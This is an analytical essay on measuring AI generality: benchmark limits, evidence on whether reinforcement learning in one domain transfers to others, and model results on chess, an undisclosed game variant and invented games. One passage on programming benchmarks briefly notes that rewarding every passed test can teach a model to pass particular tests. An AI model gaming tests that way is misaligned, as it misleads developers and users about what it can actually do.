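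They see the same mistake in benchmarks that researchers treat as measures of general ability. Such an ability would cover an open-ended range of tasks, while a benchmark is a finite collection that particular people assembled, often from whatever was convenient. A high score therefore supports a conclusion about the collection, not about general ability. One of their two main examples is ImageNet, a huge set of labelled photographs that one of its creators called an attempt to "map the entire world of objects". About 45% of the photographs in the 2011 version came from the United States and about 1% from China. The other example, GLUE, was entirely in English and did not test pragmatics, the way context affects what a sentence means. Raji and colleagues don't think a bigger benchmark would help, because it would still be a finite collection. By that reasoning, a high score on a set of obscure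 board games would not show general ability either.

The no-free-lunch theorems express a related point mathematically. Suppose a program has to label four objects 0 or 1 and has seen the correct labels of three. Whatever those three labels are, the fourth is 0 in half of the possible labelings and 1 in the other half, so any method of guessing it is right half the time on average, the same as flipping a coin. David Wolpert proved a general version in 1996, which gives equal weight to every possible problem. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) distinguishes results of this type, which depend on how the problems are weighted, from absolute ones, which don't. According to the absolute results, every learner fails on some task that another learner can master.

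So a model can be general only relative to some distribution of tasks, meaning a specification of which tasks come up and how often. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, writes this as

G_μ(A; B) = E_{τ∼μ}[Π(τ, A; B)]

Here Π is the performance of model A on task τ with a budget B of computing, time and other resources, and G is its average performance over tasks drawn from the distribution μ. G is undefined without μ, and the choice of μ can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model scores 90% on office tasks and 20% on games, and another scores 50% on both. The first averages 76% if four tasks in five are office tasks, but 34% if four in five are games. The second averages 50% in both cases.

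Majumdar also shows that a tiny change in the task distribution can turn a system that qualifies as generally intelligent into one that doesn't. This is a problem for yes-or-no verdicts, because a system may be right at the threshold, but it matters much less for averages. If performance is scored from 0 to 1, moving 1% of the weight to different tasks changes the average by at most 0.01.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that we should give up the word "general", because even human intelligence is specialised. Magnus Carlsen seems good at chess only compared with other people, since a program on an ordinary computer can easily beat him. The researchers also argue that a system spreading finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each.

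LeCun had already called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis thinks a brain is general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could in theory learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Hassabis grants that any finite system must specialise to some degree around the tasks it learns from, which is the only assumption the no-free-lunch argument requires.

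Narrowing the claim to tasks that people care about or can learn avoids this problem. As Chollet pointed out in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the no-free-lunch theorem averages evenly over every possible problem, but the problems that come up in our universe are far from an even sample. *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) makes this precise using compression. Data with a pattern can be the output of a program shorter than the data itself, but fewer than one in 500 random strings of zeros and ones can be shortened by even ten digits. Nearly all the problems in Wolpert's average are therefore noise, with no pattern to learn, and a model can be general in any sense that matters without being able to predict noise. Real datasets compress well, and neural networks favour simple patterns even outside the field they were designed for. When the researchers converted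 tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images, networks designed for photographs still learned to predict the labels.

The claim can be narrowed either to tasks people can learn or to tasks people care about. The first criterion suits neglected domains better, because developers train on the tasks people care about most. A published board game easily meets it, since the designer wrote the rules so that strangers could learn them in an evening.

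Once researchers have specified a distribution, they can sample from it. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) shows that averaging over n independent tasks reduces the error by a factor of about √n. If an estimate from a single game is typically off by 20 points, an estimate from 25 independent games is off by about 4. But 25 card games that all reward counting cards are not independent. If the errors on any two of them have a correlation of 0.5, the estimate is still off by about 14 points, and adding more card games hardly helps. This is the statistical version of Raji and colleagues' objection to extra rooms. Researchers can address it by choosing domains that differ from one another.

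### Neglected domains may be useless

A sceptic can accept all this and still doubt that performance at obscure games matters. Developers train on what customers will pay for, so neglected domains usually have little economic value. If skill in these domains is unrelated to skill at useful tasks, testing it doesn't measure the capabilities people want to track.

Raji and colleagues cite a complaint by the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff that many researchers had competed to classify irises and mushrooms without any apparent effect on botany or mycology. An earlier version of their essay, presented at a 2020 workshop, also discusses chess. Early AI researchers hoped that chess would do for their field what the fruit fly had done for genetics. But the techniques that won tournaments relied on brute-force search, and researchers learned little from them about intelligence in general. John McCarthy,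 one of the founders of AI, said it was as if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding flies to race, and had ended up with a little science and some "very fast fruit flies".

McCarthy's comparison also suggests the reply. Geneticists study fruit flies because the flies are convenient and some of what they learn about heredity applies to other species. Breeding the flies to race would have spoiled them for this purpose, and tournaments did something similar to chess by rewarding programs that could do nothing else. Nobody has yet optimized programs for a neglected domain, so it can still test transfer, whether or not anyone needs the skill itself. The 2020 essay even allows that a benchmark can measure "perhaps generalization from one domain to another".

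Researchers can check whether a particular game is a good test of transfer. Psychologists check a new test for convergent validity, meaning it agrees with other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity, meaning it agrees less with tests of other things. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. A game meant to measure how well models apply unfamiliar rules should agree more with other tests of unfamiliar rules than with a trivia quiz. If it agrees equally well with both, it may mostly be measuring how much text a model absorbed in pretraining. Researchers have plenty of unadvertised tests to compare it with, since only five of the 56 appeared in 11 major releases between April 2025 and March 2026.

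Some evidence suggests that models that do well on odd tests also tend to do well on useful ones. In Epoch AI's principal component analysis, Balrog (0.27) and WeirdML (0.26) had slightly larger weights on the general dimension than SWE-bench Verified (0.23). This doesn't prove that skill transfers between the two kinds of task, because newer models do better at nearly everything, and both odd tests are public, so developers could have trained for them.

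The sceptic might argue that if scores in a neglected game follow the ECI, the game adds nothing to it, and if they don't, we can't tell which of the two to believe. But agreement would be informative, because on the contingent view scores in the game should lag behind. If the two disagreed, we would need a third set of tasks, made up of useful work too new for developers to have trained on. If models that do better at the game than their ECI would suggest also do better at the new work than their ECI would suggest, the game is measuring something useful that the ECI misses, and if they don't, the sceptic is right about that game.

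### A weaker claim about transfer

None of these replies shows that a neglected domain measures general capability as such, but they do support a narrower claim. The average gain across a set of neglected domains shows roughly how far models' improvement extends to similar tasks without deliberate training, provided that researchers list varied domains that people can learn, exclude any that a developer appears to have targeted, fix the list before seeing scores, and publish all the results.

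Suppose models gain 30 points in trained domains and 12 in the neglected domains on the list, measured on a common scale such as the ECI's. If elicitation was adequate, the 12 points are more likely to overstate than understate how much improvement carries over, because any undetected training in the listed domains would have raised the scores. The comparison therefore gives a rough upper limit on how much of the improvement carries over to domains like those on the list. To extend that conclusion to useful work or to very different domains, researchers would need separate evidence that scores there move with scores on the list.

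## Whether reinforcement learning in some domains improves others

Comparing successive models gives a rough upper limit on how much improvement carries over to neglected domains, but only a controlled experiment can isolate the cause. Researchers take one model, train it with reasoning RL in domain A only, and test it in domain B before and after. Because nothing else changes, any difference in B beyond noise is due to the training in A.

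A model's score in domain B can rise after reinforcement learning in domain A even if no skill carried over from A. Suppose a model knows the answers to half the questions in B but states only half of those answers in a form the grading program can read, so it scores 25%. Training on almost anything with an automatic grader could teach it to state all its answers readably, which would double its score without adding to its knowledge. The better experiments therefore train other copies of the same model in other domains, by the same method, and compare the copies' scores in B.

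### One attempt or many

Most experiments report pass@1, the average chance that a model solves a problem in a single attempt. Some also report pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. If there are n problems and the model's chance of solving problem i in one attempt is p_i, then

pass@k = (1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

A model with a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@32 of 97%. If training makes it solve four of the problems 90% of the time and the other six never, its pass@1 rises to 36% while its pass@32 falls to 40%. Anyone who looked only at pass@1 would report a large improvement and miss the six problems the model can no longer solve.

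Reinforcement learning on maths can improve performance on other kinds of task. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to train two models, with 12 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on 48,000 maths problems. Training most often raised pass@1, the share of problems solved in a single attempt, and lowered pass@1024, the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, especially on maths tests. But on BoxNet, a task the 14-billion-parameter model rarely solved before this training, its pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

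A higher pass@k doesn't prove that a model can solve problems that were beyond it before, though some researchers treat it as proof. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will solve it at least once in 32 attempts about 3% of the time. If training raises the chance per attempt to 5%, that figure rises to 81%, even though the model could already solve the problem before training.

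### From puzzles and games to mathematics

The most striking gains come from training models on puzzles or games and testing them on mathematics. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley et al., 2025) describes a library of over 100 programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. Training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on the library's algorithmic tasks raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on games raised its algebra score to 45.6%, but training on some games raised its score on a different game only from 0% to 3.3%. The model therefore probably learned something more general from the games than how to play them.

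Wong, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *LogicPuzzleRL*, trained a model on seven logic puzzles, including Sudoku and nonograms, and tested it on seven maths benchmarks. Training on all seven puzzles raised the average score from 44.5% to 48.2%. Training on a single puzzle changed the average by between −0.6 points for zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in which house, and +2.3 points for nonograms. These averages give a 30-question exam the same weight as a test with over a thousand questions. When the model trained on all seven puzzles, the whole gain came from the three smallest tests, and scores on the other four fell by 0.7 points on average, so the result is weak evidence of transfer from puzzles to maths.

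A harder test of the idea used OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level problems. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) started with a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that had not yet had any RL, and trained it on four kinds of grid puzzle and no mathematics. Its pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, rose from 16% to 36%. The model first learned to imitate puzzle solutions written by DeepSeek Reasoner, which raised the score to 23%. From there, ordinary RL raised it to 29%, while a variant that gave a bonus for correct solutions the model was unlikely to write raised it to 36%. RL therefore added at most 13 of the 20 points, and ordinary RL added only 6, or six problems. The imitation stage may also have passed on some mathematical training indirectly, because DeepSeek had trained its reasoning models on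 maths, which could affect how they solve puzzles.

Training on video games can have a similar effect on models that read images. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on two simple games. In Snake, the model steers a snake towards apples on a 10 × 10 board while avoiding a rival. In Rotation, it judges whether an object has turned by 90° or 180°. On three visual mathematics benchmarks, the model's average gain was larger than that of MM-Eureka, a model trained with RL on mathematics itself.

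The training involved some mathematics, although it contained no equations or geometry diagrams. The Snake prompt included reasoning advice written by GPT-4o, such as finding the nearest apple by calculating Manhattan distances (squares across plus squares up). Removing such advice weakened the transfer. The gains also matched the content of the games, with Snake helping more on coordinates and Rotation more on angles and lengths. So the model may have been practising some of the mathematics it was later tested on.

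In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison between training domains. They trained three copies of Qwen3.5-4B with the same RL method, one on 100 games drawn as grids of text symbols, one on 100 hard maths problems and one on 100 programming problems. All three then attempted 3,100 Reasoning Gym problems. The untrained model scored 56.0%, the code-trained copy 59.0%, the maths-trained copy 62.3% and the games-trained copy 63.5%.

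The games-trained copy's lead is uncertain. The maths-trained copy did better when answers were limited to 2,000 or 8,000 tokens, and its pass@3 was slightly higher even at the full 32,000. The team trained each copy only once, so another run could reverse the order. On recent maths competitions, the games-trained copy scored 78.4%, compared with 78.6% for the untrained model. Two tests of software repair showed no clear improvement either. It is safer to conclude that all three kinds of training helped on the puzzles than that games are the best training.

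### Which parts of game reasoning carry over

A poker player can fold because a low card usually loses to a bet. Another player in the same position can list the possible cases, calculate the expected value of each choice and take the best. Both may make the right play, and RL that rewards winning treats them the same, but only the habit of listing cases and calculating is useful in a maths exam.

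Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, tried rewarding them differently. Their model, Qwen3-4B-Base, played tic-tac-toe, a very small poker game and a negotiation game against itself. GPT-4 gave its reasoning a score φ, from 0 for reasoning tied to the game to 1 for reasoning that would work anywhere. It gave another score ψ, from −1 to 1, for whether the reasoning deepened and adapted as the game went on. Training then used

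A_mod = φ × A_game + 0.2 × ψ

where A_game measures how much better the result was than the model's usual result in that role. If the model wins by card lore alone, φ is 0 and it gets no credit for the win.

On AMC23, a set of school competition problems, the untrained model scored 50%, a copy trained only on wins and losses scored 45%, and the copy that also received the extra scores reached 60%. On AIME 2024, the full method doubled the untrained model's score from 10% to 20%, a gain of three correct answers on a 30-question exam. The results suggest that practice in listing cases and calculating carries over to mathematics, but that training on wins and losses alone may not. They are weaker evidence of what games teach by themselves, since GPT-4 was in effect rewarding the kind of reasoning that mathematicians use.

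Maniparambil and colleagues examined the same question by using a program to label each step in their model's solutions. After the model was trained to imitate puzzle solutions, its attempts at olympiad problems contained 19.6 recognisable steps each, up from 2.8. It checked its work four times per attempt, having almost never done so before, and began to propose and test ideas. RL on puzzles then made it more persistent, doubling its longest unbroken run of setting up, calculating and checking from 3.2 steps to 6.6.

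RL also taught the model a worse habit of rarely doing anything but press on with its current approach, because that usually worked best once it was good at the puzzles. On the olympiad problems, it proposed ideas to test 70% less often and backtracked 80% less often. The bonus for unusual solutions restored much of this testing and backtracking, and came with the extra seven points. Puzzle practice can therefore both help and hurt a model's mathematics, and a single score shows only the net effect.

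### Where the gains stop

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models trained with RL with their pre-RL versions, using 16 benchmarks covering maths, code, medicine, law and finance. Scores rose by an average of 2.9 points in the domains each model was trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others. Without three models that each lost over 20 points, the average change in the other domains would have been positive, but 12 of the 18 models did worse outside their training domains.

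These models came from different developers who used different methods, so the team also ran a controlled experiment. It trained copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, with every copy limited to mathematics, code or knowledge-heavy subjects. The maths-trained copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere, a figure that combines a gain in code with losses in subjects such as law and medicine. When the team repeated the maths training with a Llama model, scores elsewhere rose by 1.4 points. The training therefore hurt one model elsewhere and slightly helped the other, although, as Hu and colleagues stress, the gain in mathematics exceeded the change elsewhere by about 5 points in both cases.

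*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) similarly reports that RL on mathematics preserved a model's other skills better than imitation but did little to improve them.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, tested all pairings of four domains: mathematics, science, logic (knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie) and a mixture of 36 kinds of puzzle. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from each domain. The table compares the gain in each domain from training in that domain with the average gain from training in the other three.

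| Test | Gain from its own domain (points) | Average gain from the other three (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 21.1 | 82% |
| Science | 27.3 | 13.6 | 50% |
| Puzzles | 26.7 | 3.2 | 12% |
| Logic | 76.6 | 8.5 | 11% |

RL training on knights-and-knaves puzzles improved mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics raised the puzzle score by only 3.8 points. RL can therefore appear to generalise very well or hardly at all, depending on whether a study tests transfer to mathematics or to puzzles.

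Gains from reinforcement learning may not transfer even between benchmarks in the same domain. In November 2026, *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* reported that a standard RL method improved scores on the programming benchmark it trained on but not on other programming benchmarks. Gains from methods that learned mainly from failed attempts did transfer. A program that fails a test is certainly wrong, but a wrong program can also pass, so rewarding every pass can teach a model to pass particular tests. A lack of transfer may therefore reflect the training method more than the difference between two domains.

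### Why the results disagree

| Study | Starting model | RL training | Held-out test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stojanovski and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Algorithmic tasks | Algebra | 23.8% → 52.9% |
| Stojanovski and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Games | Algebra | 23.8% → 45.6% |
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Snake and Rotation | Visual mathematics | Larger gain than a maths-trained model |
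| Maniparambil and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B, after imitating puzzle solutions | Four grid puzzles | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 | 23% → 29%, or 36% with the bonus |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Three games, with reasoning scored by GPT-4 | AIME 2024 | 10% → 20% |
| Creus Castanyer and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | 100 games | Reasoning Gym | 56.0% → 63.5% |
| Creus Castanyer and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | 100 games | Maths competitions | 78.6% → 78.4% |
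| Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Mathematics | Code and knowledge-heavy subjects | Down 1.8 points |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Puzzles | MATH500 | 40.2% → 58.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics | Puzzles | 2.1% → 5.9% |

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in how much reasoning the two domains share. In Hu and colleagues' comparisons, training on mathematics or code tended to improve both, since each involves exact steps in a fixed notation. Neither helped with law or medicine, where a model has to weigh loosely connected facts.

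Cheng and colleagues give this idea a mathematical form. They treat a solution as a choice of strategy followed by its execution, and assume that RL strengthens the strategies that worked in training. In an idealised version, the model ends up using only the strategies that its training favours for a given problem, while keeping its earlier preferences among them. Its chance of choosing a strategy that works becomes

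chance of a strategy that is both favoured and valid ÷ chance of a favoured strategy

with both chances taken from the model before training. Suppose a model facing a certain puzzle uses algebra 50% of the time, lists cases 20% of the time and searches by trial and error 30% of the time, and only trial and error works. If training favours listing cases and trial and error, the chance of success rises from 30% to 30 ÷ 50, or 60%. If it favours algebra and listing cases, the chance falls to zero. The same training can therefore help in one domain and do damage in another, with no change in how well the model carries out any strategy.

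On 240 questions, the average number of different strategies the model used per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7 after RL on mathematics. But 12.7% of its answers after RL used a strategy that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the model before RL. Some of these strategies may be new, and others may have been too rare to appear in 16 attempts.

The same training can have very different effects on different models, depending on what they already knew. When Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on identical maths problems, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on many other tasks. When Stojanovski and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models on generated maths puzzles, Qwen gained 9.7 points on the MATH benchmark and Llama gained 1.1.

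Yang and colleagues suspect that pretraining explains their lopsided results. Qwen's pretraining data probably included a great deal of mathematics and much less about knights and knaves, so almost any practice in reasoning could bring out existing mathematical ability. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of RL environments, similarly interprets the uneven transfer in an earlier study as RL drawing out knowledge that the model already had.

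An experiment with programming languages supports the idea more directly, because the researchers changed what the model had learned beforehand. *Parallel-SFT* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with RL on programming problems in one language and tested it in Go, PHP or Ruby. Training in the tested language helped steadily, but training in another language helped little and sometimes did harm, even though the algorithms were the same. The researchers suspected that the model had not learned to connect equivalent programs, because code files seldom contain the same program in two languages. They then trained the base version of the model to imitate equivalent programs in eight other languages before RL. After that, RL in C++ or Python improved performance in Go, PHP and Ruby more than it had before.

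In Yang and colleagues' experiment, most of the apparent transfer into science could be the model learning to pick an option on a multiple-choice test. Each science question has four options, so guessing would score 25%, but the model scored only 8% to 11% before training. It must often have failed to give a usable answer. Training on mathematics raised its score to 19.6% and training on logic raised it to 21.5%, both still below guessing. Only training on science took it well above 25%, to 36.9%.

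Models sometimes improve in other domains while barely improving at the task they were trained on, which makes those gains hard to explain as skill learned from that task. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a model on games, and it improved much more at algebra than at games. Hu and colleagues trained a copy of their model on knowledge-heavy subjects, and it got worse at those subjects but better at mathematics. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that RL on ordinary chat prompts, with another model judging the answers, improved mathematics and code nearly as much as RL on maths problems did. If training on chat works about as well as training on mathematics, much of the gain in mathematics probably comes from getting the model to use what it already knows.

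*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model that improved on four general benchmarks after training to find counterexamples to mathematical claims. The paper attributes the gains to transfer rather than to familiarity with the benchmarks' answer formats, because the training never used those formats. The model could still have learned a general habit of ending with a clear answer. Training in other domains also doesn't always help mathematics. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), training on database queries lowered the accuracy that the method could guarantee in mathematics by 4 points.

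A model may also do better because it works longer on each problem. This probably explains part of the olympiad result, since the Olmo model went from very brief solutions to many-step ones. It can't explain Creus Castanyer and colleagues' result, because the average answer fell from 12,100 tokens to 7,700 after games practice. The share of answers that hit the length limit also fell, from 22.6% to 6.5%. That 16-point drop is about twice the gain in accuracy, so finishing within the limit could account for much of the improvement. The maths-trained and code-trained copies also hit the limit less often.

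To tell whether RL improved a model's skill or just taught it to give clear, finished answers, researchers could report how many answers were unreadable or unfinished before and after training. They could also give every copy of the model the same short practice in answering clearly before RL starts. If scores still improve after RL, skill is a more likely cause.

### From small open models to leading ones

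All the controlled experiments above use models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and most train them on a single narrow kind of task. The leading developers train much larger models on many domains at once. It isn't obvious whether these differences should make transfer greater or smaller.

Training on a broad range of tasks is a reason to expect more improvement in other domains. A model that has practised hundreds of different tasks is more likely to have practised something that resembles a new one, and a strategy that works in many domains is rewarded in all of them. Wong and colleagues' model did better after training on seven puzzles than after training on any single one. But variety isn't enough by itself. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to their maths training, coding improved but many other domains did not.

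Reinforcement learning in one domain may improve others less in leading models, because they have already learned to reason at length, finish on time and answer in the required form, and a model can make those improvements only once. Hu and colleagues may have found so little transfer because their 1.5-billion-parameter model had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3.5-4B was already good at maths competitions, and training on games did not improve its results in them. The large gains in mathematics came from models that started with much lower scores.

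Making models larger doesn't clearly help RL gains spread to other domains either. Hu and colleagues compared related models of up to 32 billion parameters and found that gains within the practised domains grew faster with size than gains outside them. The gap also widened during training, then levelled off. Cheng and colleagues could predict their models' maths scores from the amount of compute, up to nearly twice what they had used to fit the curve, but their predictions for coding and planning were less reliable. An outsider who knew how much RL a developer had done would therefore still have trouble predicting its effect on a distant domain.

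Larger models provide some direct evidence, but it isn't experimental. When Stojanovski and colleagues gave their new puzzles to the leading models of early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 63.5% and DeepSeek-R1 59.5%. Models without comparable RL did much worse, with Llama 4 Maverick scoring 41.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40.3%. We would expect this gap if RL on mathematics and code carried over to puzzles at full scale, but also if OpenAI and DeepSeek had trained on similar puzzles, which they could have done without saying so.

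Only developers can settle whether reinforcement learning in some domains improves others. They would have to deliberately leave a domain out of training and test the model in it before and after RL. The small experiments show that transfer can happen and that several other effects can be mistaken for it, but they don't give a transfer rate that applies to GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

### Transfer into neglected domains

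Most of the successes above show transfer to mathematics, one of the domains that developers train on most. A neglected-domain test depends on transfer in the opposite direction, from mathematics, code and office work to a domain that developers ignore. The deep and contingent views differ on this kind of transfer, and far fewer experiments have examined it.

The results so far are mostly weak. In Stojanovski and colleagues' experiments, training on algebra raised scores on games by 0.8 points but lowered scores on ARC-style grid puzzles by 2.3. Training on logic lowered the games score by 0.8, and even training on games lowered the grid-puzzle score by 2.2. Wu and colleagues found almost no transfer into less popular programming languages until they prepared the model for it. The best result comes from Creus Castanyer and colleagues, whose model gained 6.3 points on a broad mixture of puzzles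 after training on only 100 maths problems.

Xie and colleagues tested their model on seven Atari games that it hadn't practised, and its total score rose from 1,253 to 2,251. The games count points very differently, so the total is a poor measure of overall improvement. Ms. Pacman accounts for 700 of the 998 extra points and Space Invaders for another 195, while the Pong score didn't change and the Breakout score fell from 9 to 0. The experiment also tested transfer only from games to other games, and AI researchers have used Atari games for over a decade, so it shows little about transfer from mathematics or code to an obscure game.

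None of these domains is a good substitute for one that nobody optimized for. Go is a widely used programming language, and Stojanovski and colleagues published their puzzles so that others could train on them. The puzzles in Yang and colleagues' test come closer, at least for a small model that had probably seen few of them. Training on mathematics raised that model's puzzle score from 2.05% to 5.85%, which seems negligible next to the rise in its mathematics score from 40.6% to 66.3%.

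But percentage points understate progress when scores are near zero. In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, capability determines the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. These odds roughly tripled on both the puzzles and the mathematics test, so if the two tests had the same slope, the gains would be equally large under the formula. Training on the puzzles themselves multiplied the odds by about 17, far more than training on mathematics did. Because the puzzle scores were so low, a few easy items could also account for the whole gain from training on mathematics.

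A better experiment would start with a model that already reasons well, train separate copies on mathematics, code and ordinary chat, and test them all on obscure games chosen beforehand. The games should be ones the original model wins perhaps a third of the time, so that both gains and losses are visible. If the maths and code copies improved more than the chat copy in several repeated runs, the extra improvement would probably not come from clearer answers, and its size would be a fair estimate of how much reasoning skill had transferred to domains nobody trained for.

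## How models perform in obscure and undisclosed games

Only developers could run that experiment on their leading models. Outsiders can run a cruder one by testing successive releases on games that are less and less likely to have been in the training data. Chess is a sensible place to start because the training data probably contains more about it than about any other game.

### Chess, familiar and scrambled

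In Chess Puzzles, a model reads a position as a line of text and submits a move as two squares, such as b1c3. It gets credit only if the move matches the engine's choice. When Epoch AI published the test in December 2025, no leading model reached 40%, even though their training data included a lot of chess commentary.

The best model was probably worse than all five of Epoch AI's human players, although its score was about the same as the weakest player's 40%. The players' puzzles were harder than average, and models score about 5 points lower on them than on the full set of 100, so a model with 40% on the full set would probably get about 35% on the players' puzzles. Poor elicitation explains little of this gap, since scores were broadly similar when Epoch AI reran every model it could with its improved harness in October 2026.

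Most models used to fail at playing a whole game. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin et al., 2025) had 44 models play 30 games each against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. Models trained to reason won 45.4% of their games on average, and the others won 0.7%. Most of the weaker group's losses didn't reflect chess skill, because in 71.9% of games the model failed to produce a valid action, even though it could ask for a list of legal moves. One of the best models, OpenAI's o3 at its low reasoning setting, earned a rating of about 758 against a chess engine, slightly above the average player on Chess.com. All these models are now well out of date.

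Chess also lets researchers rank tasks by their distance from the training data without seeing the data. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) uses three sets of 500 positions. The well-known positions each occur at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. For the second set, a program played ten random moves for each side and kept only positions missing from the database. These positions still look roughly like chess. For the third, the program scattered the two kings and up to ten other pieces a side across the board, creating legal positions that would hardly ever arise in a real game.

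A move's loss is how much it worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, up to a maximum of 1,000. An illegal move counted as 1,000. The table gives the average loss per move. Some of the GPT-5 figures are back-calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Model and setting | Well-known positions | After random moves | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 51 | 493 | 846 |
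| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 12 | 72 | 299 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking off | 35 | 434 | 830 |

Every model got worse in the order the researchers had fixed beforehand. The increase in illegal moves is the most striking result, because a bishop moves the same way on every board. Gemini's share of illegal moves rose from 0.2% in well-known positions to 51.6% on scattered boards, and Claude's rose from 2.2% to 72%.

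Some of these results are less damning than they look. Pleiss and colleagues counted unreadable answers as illegal moves, and 14.4% of Claude's answers were unreadable, nearly half of all its illegal moves. Gemini had almost no unreadable answers, though, and the overall pattern held when the team used a second notation that the models had also supplied. Scattered boards may also be harder to play. The player to move can start in check, which makes most normally legal moves illegal. The study had no group of human players, whose results would show how much of the decline comes from difficulty.

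Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. Their evidence is that the ratio of GPT-5's loss on scattered boards to its loss in well-known positions rose from about 16 with minimal reasoning to about 25 with moderate reasoning. But the ratio rose because the loss in well-known positions had fallen almost to zero. Reasoning cut the loss by 77% in well-known positions, 85% after random moves and 65% on scattered boards. If reasoning mainly helped the model remember, the loss should have fallen most in the positions the model had seen most often.

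The same problem affects the finding that progress is slowing. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's loss on scattered boards was only 5.7% lower than GPT-4o's, but with moderate reasoning it was about 67% lower. Reasoning was one of the main things OpenAI added between those two models, so testing GPT-5 with minimal reasoning leaves out much of the progress.

The newest model in the study dates from February 2026 and ran with extended thinking off, so the figures probably understate how well current models perform. Finding out how much of the gap remains would require a rerun with reasoning on. GPT-5 certainly still showed a gap, losing about the value of a knight or bishop per move on scattered boards even with moderate reasoning. These results fit the intermediate view, in which ability carries over but fades with distance. They also avoid the usual circularity, because nobody used the scores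 to decide which positions were distant.

### A game without a name

Mystery Game Puzzles copies the design of the chess test. A program samples random games of an unnamed variant, runs each to the middle, and keeps 100 positions that have a single best move. In August 2026, a month after publication, Epoch AI wrote that models had improved on these puzzles even though post-training on the game seemed unlikely.

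The improvement on this variant is evidence against the strict contingent view, which predicts flat scores where nobody has paid for training. The evidence is weaker because the variant comes from a well-known game. A model that had become better at the original game, or just at searching through moves internally, would improve at the variant without having to adapt to anything very strange.

Epoch AI's essay doesn't give the size of the improvement, which matters because the test has only 100 positions. A model with a true success rate of 40% can easily score anywhere from 30% to 50%, so a rise of 8 points from one release to the next could be luck. A steady climb over six releases is unlikely to be. Chess Puzzles is a natural comparison because it has the same format and number of items. If the same models had improved much more at chess, that would suggest either that developers had worked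 on chess or that the huge literature on the game had helped. Similar gains in both would suggest that the improvement came from reasoning that the two games share.

Epoch AI withholds the prompt, the positions and the transcripts, so readers would have to take much on trust even if they had scores for each model. They can't tell whether the prompt explains the rules well, or whether a model that fails has misread the board, made an illegal move or submitted nothing, although Epoch AI records missing answers separately from wrong ones. Scores on the mystery game would also rise if newer models were simply better at finishing within their token budget, and outsiders couldn't distinguish that from better play. Readers also can't judge how much the variant differs from its parent game, which determines how impressive the improvement is.

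### Games written for the test

Writing new games is a less secretive way to stop developers from preparing. gg-bench has 126 such games, most with simple rules. In Isolation, two players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13. Neither may claim a square next to one that either player has claimed, and a player who cannot move loses. In Prime Claim, players take turns claiming the numbers from 1 to 25. A prime adds its value to the player's score, while a composite number also gives the opponent points for its factors.

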